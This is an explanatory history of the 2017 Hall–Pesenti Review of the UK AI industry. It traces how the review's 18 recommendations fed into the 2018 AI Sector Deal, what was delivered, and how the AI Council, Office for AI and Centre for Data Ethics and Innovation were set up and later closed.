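# The 2017 Hall–Pesenti Review and the UK's first AI bodies

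## What the Hall–Pesenti Review was asked to do and what it recommended

The Hall–Pesenti Review is an independent report to the British government on how to grow the UK's artificial intelligence (AI) industry. Dame Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at the University of Southampton, and Jérôme Pesenti, then chief executive of the AI company BenevolentTech, published it on 15 October 2017 under the title *Growing the artificial intelligence industry in the UK*. Of its 18 recommendations, the two most important for the institutions that followed were to create an AI Council to coordinate the field and to make the Alan Turing Institute, founded in 2015 for data science, the national institute for AI as well. Ministers based the AI Sector Deal of April 2018 on the review. They also created a civil service unit, the Office for AI, which was not among the recommendations.

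### The commission

The review came out of Theresa May's Industrial Strategy, an economic programme that her government opened for consultation on 23 January 2017. Its main offer to business was the "sector deal", an agreement in which an industry and the government each commit money and actions. In the UK government's *PM unveils plans for a modern Industrial Strategy fit for Global Britain*, ministers said they might remove regulatory barriers, use trade deals to raise exports, or help create new institutions for leadership, innovation and skills. They welcomed early work from five sectors, including life sciences, nuclear power and the creative industries. AI was not one of them and was mentioned, with robotics, only as a technology that a new research fund might support. But ministers were open to deals with any sector that could organise itself behind strong leadership, so an AI industry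 that wanted one needed somebody to speak for it.

Five weeks later, the government chose two people to carry out the review, which it announced in its Digital Strategy of 1 March 2017. The review came under Karen Bradley, the Culture Secretary, whose department handled digital policy, and Greg Clark, the Business Secretary, who ran the Industrial Strategy. According to the UK government's *£17 million boost for the UK's booming artificial intelligence sector*, the reviewers were to identify what AI needed to grow in Britain and consider how government and industry could support it together. The same announcement mentioned a possible sector deal. Scientific Computing World quoted a similar description from the Digital Strategy, which called for a review of how Britain could "create the conditions for the artificial intelligence industry to thrive".

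Both reviewers worked in the field. Hall was a non-executive director of the Digital Catapult, a technology innovation centre. The review recommended that the centre help write guidance for business. Pesenti had co-founded Vivisimo, a text-mining and search company that IBM bought, and had then led the development of IBM's Watson platform. He soon left BenevolentTech, and by April 2018 the UK government listed him as vice-president of AI at Facebook, now Meta. That month, he and Hall signed the opening statement of the AI Sector Deal with two secretaries of state.

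Hall and Pesenti had a little over seven months for the review. BEIS, the business department, wrote in *Introduction to Sector Deals* (2017) that the review involved a wide range of business leaders, academics and research councils. The Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences, which had published its own report on machine learning, contributed to the review, according to its *Response to 'Growing the Artificial Intelligence Industry in the UK'* (2017).

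The review was independent in the sense that neither Hall nor Pesenti was a civil servant and ministers did not write the recommendations. But the government launched it in a press release headed *Industry-led review details plans to supercharge UK Artificial Intelligence (AI) industry* (2017). *Southampton Professor calls for UK to make the most of its AI* (2017), from the University of Southampton, quotes Clark thanking "the industry" for the review and calling it the industry's vision. The review is probably best read as an opening bid for a sector deal, which two well-placed people wrote after wide consultation.

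### The case for action and the £630 billion figure

The reviewers said they aimed to make Britain the best place in the world for businesses developing and deploying AI. Hall explained the worry behind this aim in an article for the National Infrastructure Commission, which advises ministers on infrastructure. Only one in ten British AI firms had reached the late "growth" stage of funding, compared with one in five in the United States. Britain did have good companies. Google had bought DeepMind and kept DeepMind's headquarters in London, and according to a study by Coadec, a group that campaigns for start-ups, founders had been starting a new AI company almost every week for three years.

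The much bigger estimate that AI could add £630 billion to the British economy by 2035 got the attention. The reviewers took it from a press release by the consultancy Accenture, *Artificial Intelligence Poised to Double Annual Economic Growth Rate* (2016), but PharmaTimes' *AI could bring £630bn to UK by 2035* (2017) reported it as the review's own conclusion.

The model behind the release, from Purdy and Daugherty's *Why artificial intelligence is the future of growth*, projects Britain's output in 2035 at $3,206 billion without AI and $4,020 billion once the economy has absorbed it. The difference of $814 billion, about a quarter of the baseline, is extra output in that year alone, not a cumulative total. Because the exchange rate changed, the same $814 billion was £654 billion in the government's announcement of February 2017 and £630 billion in October.

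To reach their estimate, Purdy and Daugherty began with published estimates of the share of workers' tasks that machines could perform. They assumed that the economy would reach half of that potential by 2035, adjusted for each country's readiness to adopt new technology, and held total employment constant. More importantly, they counted AI as a factor of production in its own right, a sort of additional workforce, whereas economists usually treat a new technology as something that makes existing workers and equipment more productive. Only about $78 billion of the estimated British gain, roughly a tenth, comes from the usual productivity effect, and the rest depends on treating AI as a separate factor.

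The baseline also looks too high now. The 2016 model put Britain's growth without AI at 2.5% a year, whereas Accenture's *UK Has Potential to Nearly Double Economic Growth* (2024) started from 1.6%.

An estimate like this can support the claim that AI might matter a great deal to national output if firms adopt it widely, but it can't show what the review was worth. Accenture published it five months before the review was commissioned, and its model doesn't include the proposals for data trusts, PhD places or an AI Council. Nobody estimated how much of the £630 billion would have come without the review. Ministers were not very attached to the figure either. Six weeks after the launch, BEIS introduced the coming AI deal with a different estimate, £232 billion by 2030.

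### The 18 recommendations

The reviewers sorted their proposals into four groups. The table condenses the official text of each proposal from the UK government's *Recommendations of the review* (2017) and shows who was to act on it.

| No. | Recommendation | Who was to act |
|---|---|---|
| | **Data** | |
| 1 | Run a programme to develop data trusts for secure, mutually beneficial sharing | Government and industry |
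| 2 | Make publicly funded research publish its data in machine-readable form, with clear rights information, and openly where possible | Government |
| 3 | Move towards a default that the right to read published research includes the right to mine it, unless the product substitutes for the original | "The UK", with government to weigh AI uses |
| | **Skills** | |
| 4 | Produce public information that breaks down stereotypes and widens participation | Government, industry and academia |
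| 5 | Sponsor a Masters programme in AI, with a first cohort of 300 students | Industry |
| 6 | Explore demand for one-year conversion Masters degrees for graduates in other subjects | Universities, with employers and students |
| 7 | Create at least 200 more PhD places in AI, and add to them every year | Government and universities |
| 8 | Develop advanced online and professional courses that lead to an MSc | Universities |
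| 9 | Create international Turing AI Fellowships, with a recruitment fund and open access for eligible experts from abroad | No lead named; the Institute as partner |
| | **Research** | |
| 10 | Make the Alan Turing Institute the national institute for AI and data science | No lead named |
| 11 | Use clear and, where possible, common rules for licensing intellectual property and forming spin-out companies | Universities |
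| 12 | Coordinate demand for computing capacity and negotiate for researchers as a group | The Institute, two research councils (EPSRC and STFC) and Jisc, the universities' digital services body |
| | **Uptake** | |
| 13 | Establish a UK AI Council | Government, with industry and experts |
| 14 | Develop a framework for explaining decisions that AI systems make or assist | The Information Commissioner's Office and the Institute |
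| 15 | Expand export and investment support for AI businesses | Department for International Trade |
| 16 | Write practical guidance on adopting AI | techUK, with the Royal Academy of Engineering, the Digital Catapult and industry |
| 17 | Prepare the public sector to use AI and spread good practice | Government |
| 18 | Design publicly funded innovation challenges to attract AI, some of them using public sector data | Government |

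Pesenti called the proposals "deliberately specific" in the UK government's launch release. That is fair for the Masters and PhD places, the only two items with a number, but less so for conversion degrees, where universities only had to explore demand. None of the 18 recommendations specifies a sum of money or a deadline. Seven fall wholly to companies, universities, a regulator or research bodies, so ministers could accept them but had no direct means of delivering them.

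The list of recommendations starts with data, and the data trust was the review's most novel idea. An AI company needs data to train its systems, and the useful data often sits with a hospital, a transport operator or another firm. The holder fears breaking privacy law or giving away something valuable, and a small start-up can't afford to negotiate every exchange from scratch. Hall and Pesenti proposed a tested, reusable framework of agreements that the two sides could adopt and adapt. The name is slightly misleading, because a trust in English law is an arrangement in which trustees hold property for somebody else's benefit, while the proposed data trusts were not to be legal entities. Some early coverage blurred this distinction. Artificial Lawyer's *UK Gov-Backed Report Calls for AI Data Trusts; Praises Legal Sector* (2017) described them as legally binding, long-term arrangements, and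 Hall called them "legal frameworks". These descriptions are compatible with the review's proposal up to a point, since a set of contracts can bind its parties without creating a new body, but they left plenty of room for people to mean different things by the term.

Hall expected data trusts to take time to produce results. In her National Infrastructure Commission article, she wanted a Data Trusts Support Organisation to help build them one sector at a time. The government would fund it at first, and it would be based at an independent body such as the Royal Society or the Open Data Institute, a non-profit that promotes data sharing. She considered transport a strong candidate for an early trial because open data about London's network had already led to apps such as Citymapper. She saw more potential in health but thought it would be harder because the records are so confidential.

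The proposal on text and data mining, the automated analysis of large bodies of text, concerned copyright law. British law already let people with lawful access to a work copy it for analysis, but only for non-commercial research. The review proposed a default right to mine any published research one may read, as long as the use doesn't compete with the original. This would have helped companies too.

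On skills, the review recommended that industry sponsor Masters students, most of whom would go on to apply AI, and that government and universities create PhD places. It also called for a more diverse workforce, which Hall supported on technical as well as social grounds. She argued that a wider range of people would be less likely to build their own biases into the data and the systems.

For research, the reviewers recommended changing an existing institution rather than founding another. They wanted the Institute to become "truly national and no longer limited to five universities", and to adopt a stated aim that put AI at the centre of its mission. They gave it a part in four of the 18 recommendations: its own new status, the fellowships, the negotiations over computing and the framework for explaining AI decisions. That was a lot to ask of a two-year-old organisation, and the official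 list contains nothing about extra funding for it. When Pesenti summarised the review as "three fundamentals" at the launch, he named data, skills and uptake but left out research.

The AI Council was meant to keep the work moving across the many organisations responsible for it. Hall wrote that the Council would bring together everyone with a stake in AI to see that the recommendations were carried forward. BEIS pointed to the Auto Council, a decade-long partnership between government and carmakers, as evidence that such arrangements worked.

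The reviewers did not recommend anything like the Office for AI. None of the 18 recommendations calls for a new unit inside government, and Hall's article, which covers the Council and the proposed support organisation for data trusts, mentions none either. The Office's later duties also suggest that it did not come from the review. A year into the deal, the UK government described those duties as overseeing the AI and Data Grand Challenge, a strand of the Industrial Strategy, and delivering the deal's commitments. Neither the challenge nor the deal existed in October 2017.

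### What the reviewers left out, and how people received the review

The review did not cover the ethics of AI (including who is accountable for the decisions of algorithms), the effects of AI on jobs, or robotics. It left out robotics because, as the UK government noted in the sector deal, other reviews were covering it, including *Made Smarter*, on digital technology in manufacturing.

The review touched on ethics in its recommendation on explaining AI decisions, whose stated purpose was transparency and accountability. The Royal Society noted that the review also referred to a report it had published earlier in 2017 with the British Academy, the national body for the humanities and social sciences. That report covered data governance, meaning the rules for who may use data and how. None of the review's 18 recommendations deals with a body to oversee AI. Ministers later set up the Centre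 for Data Ethics and Innovation, which the government described as a source of independent advice on the safe and ethical use of AI and data.

Early reactions were mostly positive. The Royal Society was pleased that the review contained several of its own proposals, including those on funded Masters courses, PhD training and open data. In the Society's statement, Peter Donnelly, who chaired its machine learning group, said there was still much to do to ensure that people shared in the benefits. Ottoline Leyser, who had co-chaired the data governance report, hoped that ministers would use that report to manage risks to individuals and communities. techUK, the technology industry's trade body, called the review an important step and urged the government to do more to stimulate demand for AI.

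Silicon UK's coverage of the review also mentioned warnings of significant job losses and a recent ruling by the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator. The regulator found that an arrangement between the NHS and DeepMind, which used patient data to refine a diagnostic system, broke data privacy rules.

The review's narrow scope mostly followed from its commission. Bradley and Clark asked how an industry could grow and what might go into a sector deal, and in their announcements they did not ask for views on employment or the limits of acceptable use. A reviewer who had spent seven months on those subjects would not have answered the ministers' questions. If there was a failure, it was largely that of ministers, who ordered a plan for growth without a companion study of the consequences. Hall seems to have noticed the gap, since she used part of her launch statement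 to urge scientists, companies and government to address how AI would affect society.

In two places, though, the omissions weakened the growth case itself. The £630 billion figure, the review's most quoted, rests on the optimistic assumption that total employment stays constant. Data trusts depend on public consent. The DeepMind ruling showed the trouble that could follow when a hospital and a capable company agreed to share records without securing the patients' agreement, and a standard framework between organisations would not by itself have given those patients any say.

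## The 2018 AI Sector Deal and what became of the recommendations

Ministers took about six months to turn the review into a sector deal. The first money came in the November 2017 Budget. According to UKAuthority's *Philip Hammond announces £500 million investment and measures to promote growth*, the Chancellor offered £75 million to take the recommendations forward, including new AI fellowships and funding for 450 PhD researchers.

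### From white paper to deal

The Industrial Strategy white paper, published later that month, set four "Grand Challenges": AI and data, clean growth, the future of mobility and the ageing society. These were broad changes in technology and society in which the UK government thought Britain could lead. January's consultation had mentioned AI only in passing. Sector deals were one of the tools for meeting a challenge, along with regulation and research funding, and ministers described the coming AI deal as "an early response".

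The white paper also changed some of the reviewers' numbers. Hall and Pesenti had asked industry to sponsor 300 Masters students, but ministers spoke of "over 200 places". Ministers offered £45 million for extra PhDs.

Greg Clark and Matt Hancock, the new Culture Secretary, announced the AI Sector Deal on 26 April 2018. Some of its measures were not in the review, including the Office for AI, a £9 million Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, £21 million for the start-up network Tech Nation and training for up to 8,000 computer science teachers. The deal also doubled the number of "exceptional talent" visas to 2,000 a year, but these were open to engineers and artists as well as AI researchers. Computer Weekly's *Government promises £300m extra funding as part of £1bn AI sector deal* noted that a House of Lords committee had asked ministers to go further and add machine learning to the list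 of shortage skills instead of relying on 1,000 extra visas.

### Where the £1 billion came from

The government advertised the deal as worth £1 billion. The *Artificial Intelligence Sector Deal* puts it at up to £0.95 billion, made up of £603 million in "newly allocated" funding and £342 million, more than a third of the total, from existing budgets. The total excludes a further £250 million for connected and autonomous vehicles.

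Both sums mix contributions from government, industry and universities, and the deal has no table separating them. The best clue to the split is the launch announcement, the UK government's *Tech sector backs British AI industry with multi million pound investment* (2018), which mentions almost £300 million of new private investment and more than £300 million of newly allocated government funding for AI research. These add up to roughly £603 million. If that is how ministers reached the figure, the new money was about half public and half private, and new public money was only about a third of the headline total.

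"Newly allocated" funding is not necessarily new money, because a research council can newly allocate money it already holds. The deal lists £300 million from the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) for research in data science and AI, which is probably the £300 million that the government counted as newly allocated. None of the 18 recommendations had asked for general research grants, though these may have been well worth funding.

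The private £300 million is harder to pin down. Companies were to match public money with £69 million for robotics in extreme environments, an estimated £60 million for doctoral students and an anticipated £12 million for AI in service industries, which makes £141 million. The announcement also names four investments by individual firms:

- up to £110 million from Chrysalix, a Canadian venture capital firm
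- £38 million from the semiconductor company IQE
- £35 million from Global Brain, a Japanese venture capital firm
- £29 million for a research cluster involving BT

These add another £212 million, bringing the total to £353 million. That is more than the advertised figure, so ministers must have left some of it out, but the published documents don't show which part. The investments also varied a lot in how closely they related to the review. Global Brain planned to spread its £35 million over five years and across several technologies, including blockchain. Chrysalix planned to invest through a new European headquarters in Britain, but not necessarily in British firms.

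### The recommendations one by one

The table compares the commitments in the deal with what is known of their delivery. Most of the last column comes from three UK government documents, which are the progress report *AI Sector Deal* (2019), its longer version *AI Sector Deal One Year On* (2019), and *Achievements under the AI Sector Deal* (2021). These are the government's lists of its own achievements, and none of the entries rests on an independent evaluation of the deal. "Not listed" means that the item is missing from all three documents, though some work on it may still have taken place.

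| No. | Recommendation | Commitment in the deal | Known delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Data trusts | Explore them with industry | Three pilots; no working trust listed |
| 2 | Open research data | Publish more public data suited to machine learning | New rule for research data not listed |
| 3 | Right to mine research | None | Law unchanged |
| 4 | Public information on diversity | Promote diversity with the AI Council | A workshop and a commissioned study |
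| 5 | 300 sponsored Masters students | 200 a year | 18 sponsors; student numbers not listed |
| 6 | Explore conversion Masters | Assess the need | Up to 2,500 places announced |
| 7 | At least 200 more PhD places | 200 extra a year by 2020–21; 1,000 at any one time by 2025 | 16 centres, planned for 1,000 PhDs over five years |
| 8 | Advanced online courses | None | Not listed |
| 9 | Turing AI Fellowships | A first cohort of 10 | £46 million scheme; 20 more fellows in 2026 |
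| 10 | National role for the Institute | Support its expansion | New role and more university partners |
| 11 | Common rules for university spin-outs | None | Not listed |
| 12 | Joint negotiation for computing | Open a Cambridge supercomputer to AI companies | New Hartree computing centre; joint negotiation not listed |
| 13 | AI Council | Establish it | Formed by May 2019 |
| 14 | Framework for explaining AI decisions | Guidance from the regulator and the Institute | Published |
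| 15 | Export support | More trade missions and investment support | Export results not listed |
| 16 | Guidance on adopting AI | techUK and partners already at work | Not listed |
| 17 | Prepare the public sector | £20 million fund for public service technology | AI guide, procurement guidelines and purchasing system |
| 18 | AI in innovation challenges | £93 million for robotics, £20 million for services | 40 AI and data projects with £13 million |

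Three recommendations, on online courses, spin-out rules and the right to mine research, got no commitment. Universities would have had to act on the first two, and the third needed a change in copyright law. Ministers did best where they could pay for something directly, and on conversion degrees they went well beyond what the review had recommended.

The lists need careful reading because the 2021 document puts the doctoral centres, fellowships and Masters places under the words "we announced". It also includes projects that had little to do with the review, such as a research centre funded through a city deal for Derry and Strabane.

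### Data trusts

The Office for AI and Innovate UK, the government's innovation agency, worked with the Open Data Institute on three pilots, which ran from December 2018 to the end of March 2019. According to WILDLABS, a conservation technology network that took part, the Office for AI funded two of the pilots and Innovate UK funded the third.

WILDLABS and its partners looked at whether a trust could make images and sound recordings of wildlife easier to share, so that software could help detect illegal trade. The waste non-profit WRAP examined data on food waste with food and drink businesses. In the third pilot, Greenwich council and the Greater London Authority considered data about energy use, parking spaces and charging bays for electric cars, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons.

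By then the idea of a data trust had changed. Hall and Pesenti had proposed a reusable set of agreements rather than a new legal entity. The Open Data Institute defined a data trust as "a legal structure that provides independent stewardship of data", with trustees who decide what to share and with whom. This version gives the trustees a duty to look after the data, which a contract between two companies may not do. But it takes more work to set up than the cheap template that was supposed to help small firms.

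The pilots found "huge demand" from organisations that wanted to explore data trusts, though wanting to explore the idea is a much smaller commitment than handing over data. They also identified possible benefits such as lower data management costs and a fairer way to settle conflicts over access. But the research covered only scoping and design, so it couldn't show whether a running trust would increase data sharing or keep the public's confidence.

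London Economics' *Independent assessment of the Open Data Institute’s work on data trusts* (2019) considered which failures in the market for data a trust might correct. The consultancy wrote it as part of the institute's own programme and assessed the concept of data trusts, not the sector deal.

Interest later spread abroad. The Global Partnership on AI, an international body that Britain helped to found, says it commissioned a survey of 45 practitioners and researchers and a comparison of the law in 11 jurisdictions. In Britain, the government's May 2021 list of achievements still included only the three pilots.

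### Text and data mining

The deal made no commitment on the proposal about mining research papers, which has since become part of a much larger dispute. By the time ministers consulted on copyright and AI, between December 2024 and February 2025, the question was whether AI developers could train their models on copyright works of every kind. The consultation received 11,520 responses, according to *Report on copyright and artificial intelligence presented to UK Parliament* (Wilkins, 2026).

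Computer Weekly's *UK government puts brakes on opt-out copyright exemption for AI* lists four options for ministers: leave the law alone, require licences in all cases, allow data mining under a broad exception, or allow it unless the copyright holder opted out. Ministers initially preferred the opt-out. Either exception would have gone well beyond the review's proposal, which covered only published research.

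The UK government published its *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which Parliament had required by law, on 18 March 2026. In it, ministers rejected the broad exception and no longer preferred the opt-out, but did not rule out a narrower exception later. The law firm Simmons & Simmons concluded in *A masterclass in can-kicking* (2026) that the law was essentially unchanged after five years of consultation, and that copying protected works in the UK for commercial AI training still required a licence. Earlier in March, a House of Lords committee had urged a "licensing-first" approach, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026).

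The courts have not settled the matter either. Getty Images, the picture agency, sued Stability AI, which makes image-generating software, but DLA Piper notes that many of the most interesting claims were dropped at trial. The High Court did not find Stability AI liable for infringing Getty's copyright in November 2025, and Getty took the case to the Court of Appeal a year later. The title of Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* suggests that the appeal will leave much of the subject open.

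In August 2026 ministers answered Phelan's petition, *Protect creators' rights*, by saying that a review would look at best practice in disclosing training data. But in October Dame Caroline Dinenage, who chairs the Commons culture committee, wrote in the House of Commons' *AI and copyright* (2026) that it was unclear which minister was in charge of the policy. Little has changed since 2017 for a company that wants to mine the journals it subscribes to, because the copyright exception for analysis still covers only non-commercial research.

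### Masters and PhD places

The deal set a target of 200 industry-funded Masters students a year, two-thirds of the first cohort the reviewers had wanted. By May 2021 the government had named 18 sponsors, including DeepMind, Cisco, BAE Systems and Welsh Water. They had funded "additional AI Masters places and/or work-based placements", so some may have offered placements without paying for a degree. The government did not give the total number of students.

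The conversion courses grew faster. In June 2019 the Prime Minister announced 2,500 places in AI and data science, starting in 2020, with up to 1,000 government-funded scholarships for people from all backgrounds. A government-commissioned study by BCS, the professional body for computing, had found that university computing departments needed to do more to attract and keep under-represented groups, especially women.

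The PhD numbers are confusing because ministers used the figure of 1,000 for different things. Hall and Pesenti asked for at least 200 additional places, with growth every year. It isn't clear whether they meant 200 new students each year or 200 more in training at once. In the white paper, this became at least 200 extra places a year by 2020–21. In the deal, ministers added a target of at least 1,000 government-supported places "at any one time" by 2025. As digital minister, James repeated both measures in *Margot James' statement on AI Sector Deal*, but that day's press release shortened them to "1,000 new government funded AI PhDs". In February 2019 the government announced 16 centres for doctoral training that would deliver 1,000 new PhDs over five years.

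Spread evenly, that makes 200 students a year, or 12 to 13 at each centre. If the reviewers meant a yearly intake, this matches their minimum, but a steady 200 would not provide the growth they asked for. If they meant 200 extra places in total, the plan far exceeded their request.

Taking 200 students a year doesn't guarantee the 2025 target of 1,000 in training at once. If each student takes four years, the number in training levels off at 800 after four intakes, because each new group of 200 replaces 200 who finish. To keep 1,000 in training, the centres would need to take 250 a year, or the government would have to support another 200 students elsewhere.

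According to the deal, PhD enrolments in AI were just under 400 in 2015, so an extra 200 a year would have been a big increase. But EPSRC distributed the money through a call for doctoral centres that was already open, and some of the same students may have been funded without the deal. The government's contribution was up to £100 million, or about £100,000 per PhD, before any money from industry.

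None of the three government documents gives the number of students who enrolled. In May 2019 the first 200 had yet to begin, and two years later the government repeated the figure of 1,000 without reporting how many had started or finished. The 1,000 is the number of students planned and doesn't show how many people were trained.

### The Turing AI Fellowships

The reviewers proposed the fellowships mainly to recruit experts from around the world. Ministers widened the scheme to include people already working in Britain and planned a first cohort of 10. The 2018 Budget provided up to £50 million, according to Computer Weekly's *Chancellor Philip Hammond’s 2018 Budget dishes out £1.6bn for ‘advanced’ tech*, and the government later gave the figure as £46 million.

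Research Professional News' *Government announces funding package for research in artificial intelligence and bioscience* named the first five fellows: Neil Lawrence of Cambridge, Tim Dodwell of Exeter, Yarin Gal of Oxford, Maria Liakata of Warwick and Anna Scaife of Manchester. All five were also to join the Alan Turing Institute.

The fellowships have lasted longer than the deal. On 16 November 2026 UKRI, the main public funder of research, announced 20 new fellows with more than £39 million of government money, an average of nearly £2 million each. Only three hold Global Fellowships, which are meant to attract leading AI researchers to Britain. The other 17 hold Pioneer Fellowships, for experts in other subjects who want to use AI. Neil Cummins, for example, will use it to study more than a million handwritten wills, and Jocelyn Monroe will use the search for dark matter to develop AI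 that can reliably spot very rare events. This is a sensible way to spread AI through the sciences and humanities, but it is quite different from the recruitment drive that Hall and Pesenti had in mind.

### Guidance on explaining AI decisions

For guidance on explaining AI decisions, the recommendation, the commitment and the result match quite closely. Ministers included the guidance in the deal, and by May 2021 the Information Commissioner's Office and the Alan Turing Institute had published *Explaining decisions made with AI*. It gives organisations practical advice on explaining decisions made or assisted by AI to the people affected. The government also published its own framework for automated decisions in the public sector.

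It is much harder to say whether people now get better explanations, because the government's list shows that the guidance exists but not how many organisations follow it. The regulator's work on AI also continues. Privacy Laws & Business' *UK Report November 2026* (2026) included an article on what to expect from the regulator's AI code of practice.

### How the deal ended

In 2021 the government dropped the Industrial Strategy. According to a notice on its *Industrial Strategy* page, ministers had "transitioned" the strategy into a new Plan for Growth because the economic environment had changed. This left the Grand Challenges and sector deals without the strategy they belonged to, but did not cancel grants already made under them. The government's list of achievements, published that May, described the AI Sector Deal in the past tense, as "the first commitment" from government, industry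 and universities.

The change also made it easier not to finish accounting for the deal. The Office for AI was supposed to agree measures of success for each part of the deal, and the Industrial Strategy team was to challenge it on results. The 2021 list includes neither these measures nor the total spent, so readers can't tell from it how much of the £0.95 billion was spent.

The documents remained online as current policy for another four years. In June 2025 a Labour government published its own Modern Industrial Strategy, and the UK government's *Artificial Intelligence Sector Deal* page now has a withdrawal notice directing readers to that strategy.

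## The AI Council and the Office for AI, from creation to closure

The AI Council and the Office for AI outlasted the Industrial Strategy that produced them. The Council was a committee of outside experts who advised ministers, and the Office was a team of civil servants who ran the sector deal's programmes and wrote policy. The government closed the Council in June 2023. It later absorbed the Office into the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which Rishi Sunak had set up in 2023. It broke up DSIT in July 2026.

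### How the two bodies fitted together

The Office for AI belonged to both the business department (BEIS) and the culture department (DCMS). Hall later told a House of Lords inquiry that it was difficult for the Office to advise the whole of government, industry and the funding agencies while straddling two departments (Communications and Digital Committee, *Corrected oral evidence*, 2023).

Both departments' secretaries of state approved the UK government's *AI Council Terms of Reference*, which defined the Council as a non-statutory committee. No Act of Parliament had created it, and ministers could close it without one. Members volunteered as individuals, gave about two days a quarter and met four times a year. The civil servants in the Office, who received the Council's advice, also supplied its secretariat, advised on its annual priorities and, with the chair, kept its membership under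 review.

The Council's strongest source of influence was a rule that departments had to respond to any recommendation by its next meeting. Ministers also had to attend at least once a year. But its terms gave it no research budget and no right to see government papers.

The review had recommended a Council to "help coordinate and grow AI in the UK", in the words of the UK government's official list, and Hall had expected it to see the other recommendations through. The Council's terms left out most of this. Members were to exchange ideas, give advice, share expertise, watch for new technologies and raise the profile of the AI and Data Grand Challenge. The terms did not mention the review or give the Council the job of checking whether the sector deal was being delivered, which stayed with civil servants.

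### What the House of Lords asked for

The House of Lords committee on AI, which reported in April 2018, worried that the new institutions would overlap and conflict. The UK government's *Government response to House of Lords Artificial Intelligence Select Committee’s Report* (2018) reprints the committee's recommendations. The committee wanted the Office for AI to write a national policy framework, with the AI Council overseeing it. It also wanted the Office to coordinate the Council, the Alan Turing Institute and the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), and all the new bodies to agree their work programmes with one another every quarter.

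The committee further asked which Cabinet minister was responsible for AI and where the public should take AI complaints that did not involve data protection. It also wanted an annual progress report to Parliament.

Ministers replied in June 2018 and left most of this unanswered. They answered the recommendations on leadership and roles together in three paragraphs about the Alan Turing Institute, including its funding and staffing. These paragraphs mention neither the framework nor a responsible Cabinet minister, and don't deal with complaints. On annual reports, the government said the Industrial Strategy's standard arrangements applied and the Office's reporting duties would depend on later decisions. It put off most of the recommendations on the CDEI because it was about to consult on that body's role.

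The government had little to describe yet because it was still considering the Council's terms and possible members. But the Lords had asked for clear roles because the bodies were new, and it is harder to sort out who does what once several organisations have started work.

The government did agree with the committee that a general law on AI would be inappropriate at that stage and that existing regulators should deal with AI in their own sectors. It repeated this idea in its white paper five years later.

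### The Council's members and its AI Roadmap

Tabitha Goldstaub, an entrepreneur who co-founded the technology festival CogX, chaired the Council. She was also the government's AI Business Champion, and ITPro's *Expert appointments boost government's AI Council* described her task as advising on how to work with businesses to increase their use of AI. The UK government's *AI Council* page lists 19 members, including Lila Ibrahim of DeepMind, Marc Warner of the AI company Faculty, Ann Cairns of Mastercard, Rachel Dunscombe of the NHS Digital Academy and Adrian Smith, who ran the Alan Turing Institute.

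Hall was a member too, with the title of UK AI Skills Champion. The Council's three priorities were skills and diversity, frameworks for sharing data, and public understanding of AI. Under the third, it aimed at "tackling negative perceptions" to boost confidence in the technology. This aim is hard to reconcile with the Lords' advice that public bodies should not try to promote an entirely positive view of AI, and should explain the risks as well.

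The Council and the Alan Turing Institute published a survey of people working in AI. The Council also continued the work on data trusts by examining three legal mechanisms for looking after data responsibly with the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body. The Council's main product was the AI Roadmap of 6 January 2021. The AI Council's *Executive summary* (2021) set out long-term ambitions and near-term steps for every government department, and cited estimates that AI could raise Britain's GDP by 10% in 2030.

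The government published a National AI Strategy later that year. When it closed the Council, it said that the members had played a key role in developing the strategy. Hall also told the Communications and Digital Committee that the Council had advised on the strategy while working with the Office for AI. Both had reason to overstate the Council's role, since ministers were thanking members they had just let go and Hall was describing her own work, but there is no obvious reason to doubt that the Council was involved.

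It is much harder to say what the Council changed. The usual test, looking for the Roadmap's proposals in the strategy, works badly here because the Council and the Office collaborated so closely. The UK government's terms required the Council to keep the Office informed of its likely findings throughout any project. The Office advised the Council on its priorities and then helped to write the strategy. If the same proposal is in both documents, the Council may have persuaded the Office, or the Office may have told the Council what ministers would accept.

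Events after publication are a better guide to the Council's influence. By October 2023 Hall could not say whether Britain had a functioning AI strategy. She thought its aims were still right, but that skills, education and adoption by business had been given less priority than the safety of the most advanced models. She made an exception for research, where UKRI was still funding doctoral training. This suggests that the Council had some influence over what the government wrote but rather little over what it did next.

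Hall also said that the Council had written to a minister about large language models, the systems behind chatbots, before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. She thought the minister was George Freeman. She cited the letter in reply to critics who said that British academics had missed these models. The letter was private, so outsiders can't judge how good its warning was.

### The Office and the March 2023 white paper

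The Office's last major product was the March 2023 white paper on AI regulation. It set out principles for existing regulators to apply in their own fields and proposed no new AI law, while the European Union was preparing one. The Record's *British government quietly sacks entire board of independent AI advisers* quotes a former senior CDEI official as saying that the Office had struggled "to gain any traction with the government" and that its white papers had been repeatedly delayed.

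The delay mattered because, as Hall pointed out, the Office had written the paper before ChatGPT's release. She still supported its principles and liked the room it left for innovation, but she thought the new systems had strengthened the case for regulation. She also asked whether the regulators needed a specialist agency to coordinate them. Jeremy Silver, who ran the Digital Catapult, also worried about regulators acting separately on problems that cut across sectors, and he wanted more in the paper about helping British companies adopt AI.

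In the white paper, which the Council had helped the Office to develop, the government also promised to review the Council's role and consider how best to bring in expertise.

### The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation

The CDEI is a useful comparison because it was an ethics body that ministers added to the review's proposals. Computer Weekly's *UK government quietly disbands data ethics advisory board* dates its launch to June 2018 and gives its original remit as anticipating gaps in the rules for AI and data, setting out good practice and advising on the need for regulation.

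On paper, the CDEI had a stronger design than the AI Council. It had its own staff and projects. Its advisory board was chosen through the standard public appointments process, while the Council's members were invited by the chair and the secretaries of state. People inside the CDEI assumed at first that it would move out of government, either as an arm's-length body or with powers in law.

Even so, the former official told The Record that ministers had lost interest in the CDEI's work, which by then had continued under four prime ministers and seven secretaries of state. In 2023 the government brought the CDEI fully inside DSIT. One of its most developed projects was a standard for public bodies to publish information about the algorithms they use in decisions about people, but the CDEI couldn't make departments use it. A former board member said that central government had not adopted the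 standard widely and that the white paper did not promote it.

### The closures of 2023

The Council's last meeting, on 21 June 2023, lasted an hour and a half. According to the minutes in the AI Council's *Artificial Intelligence Council* (2023), Chloe Smith, the Science Secretary, told members that their terms were ending. An official said DSIT wanted a more flexible structure, in which experts from across technology would advise it as needed. The members asked that the new arrangement still challenge the government. They spent the rest of the meeting discussing regulators and AI safety research, and said Britain should try to influence AI technologies before their release.

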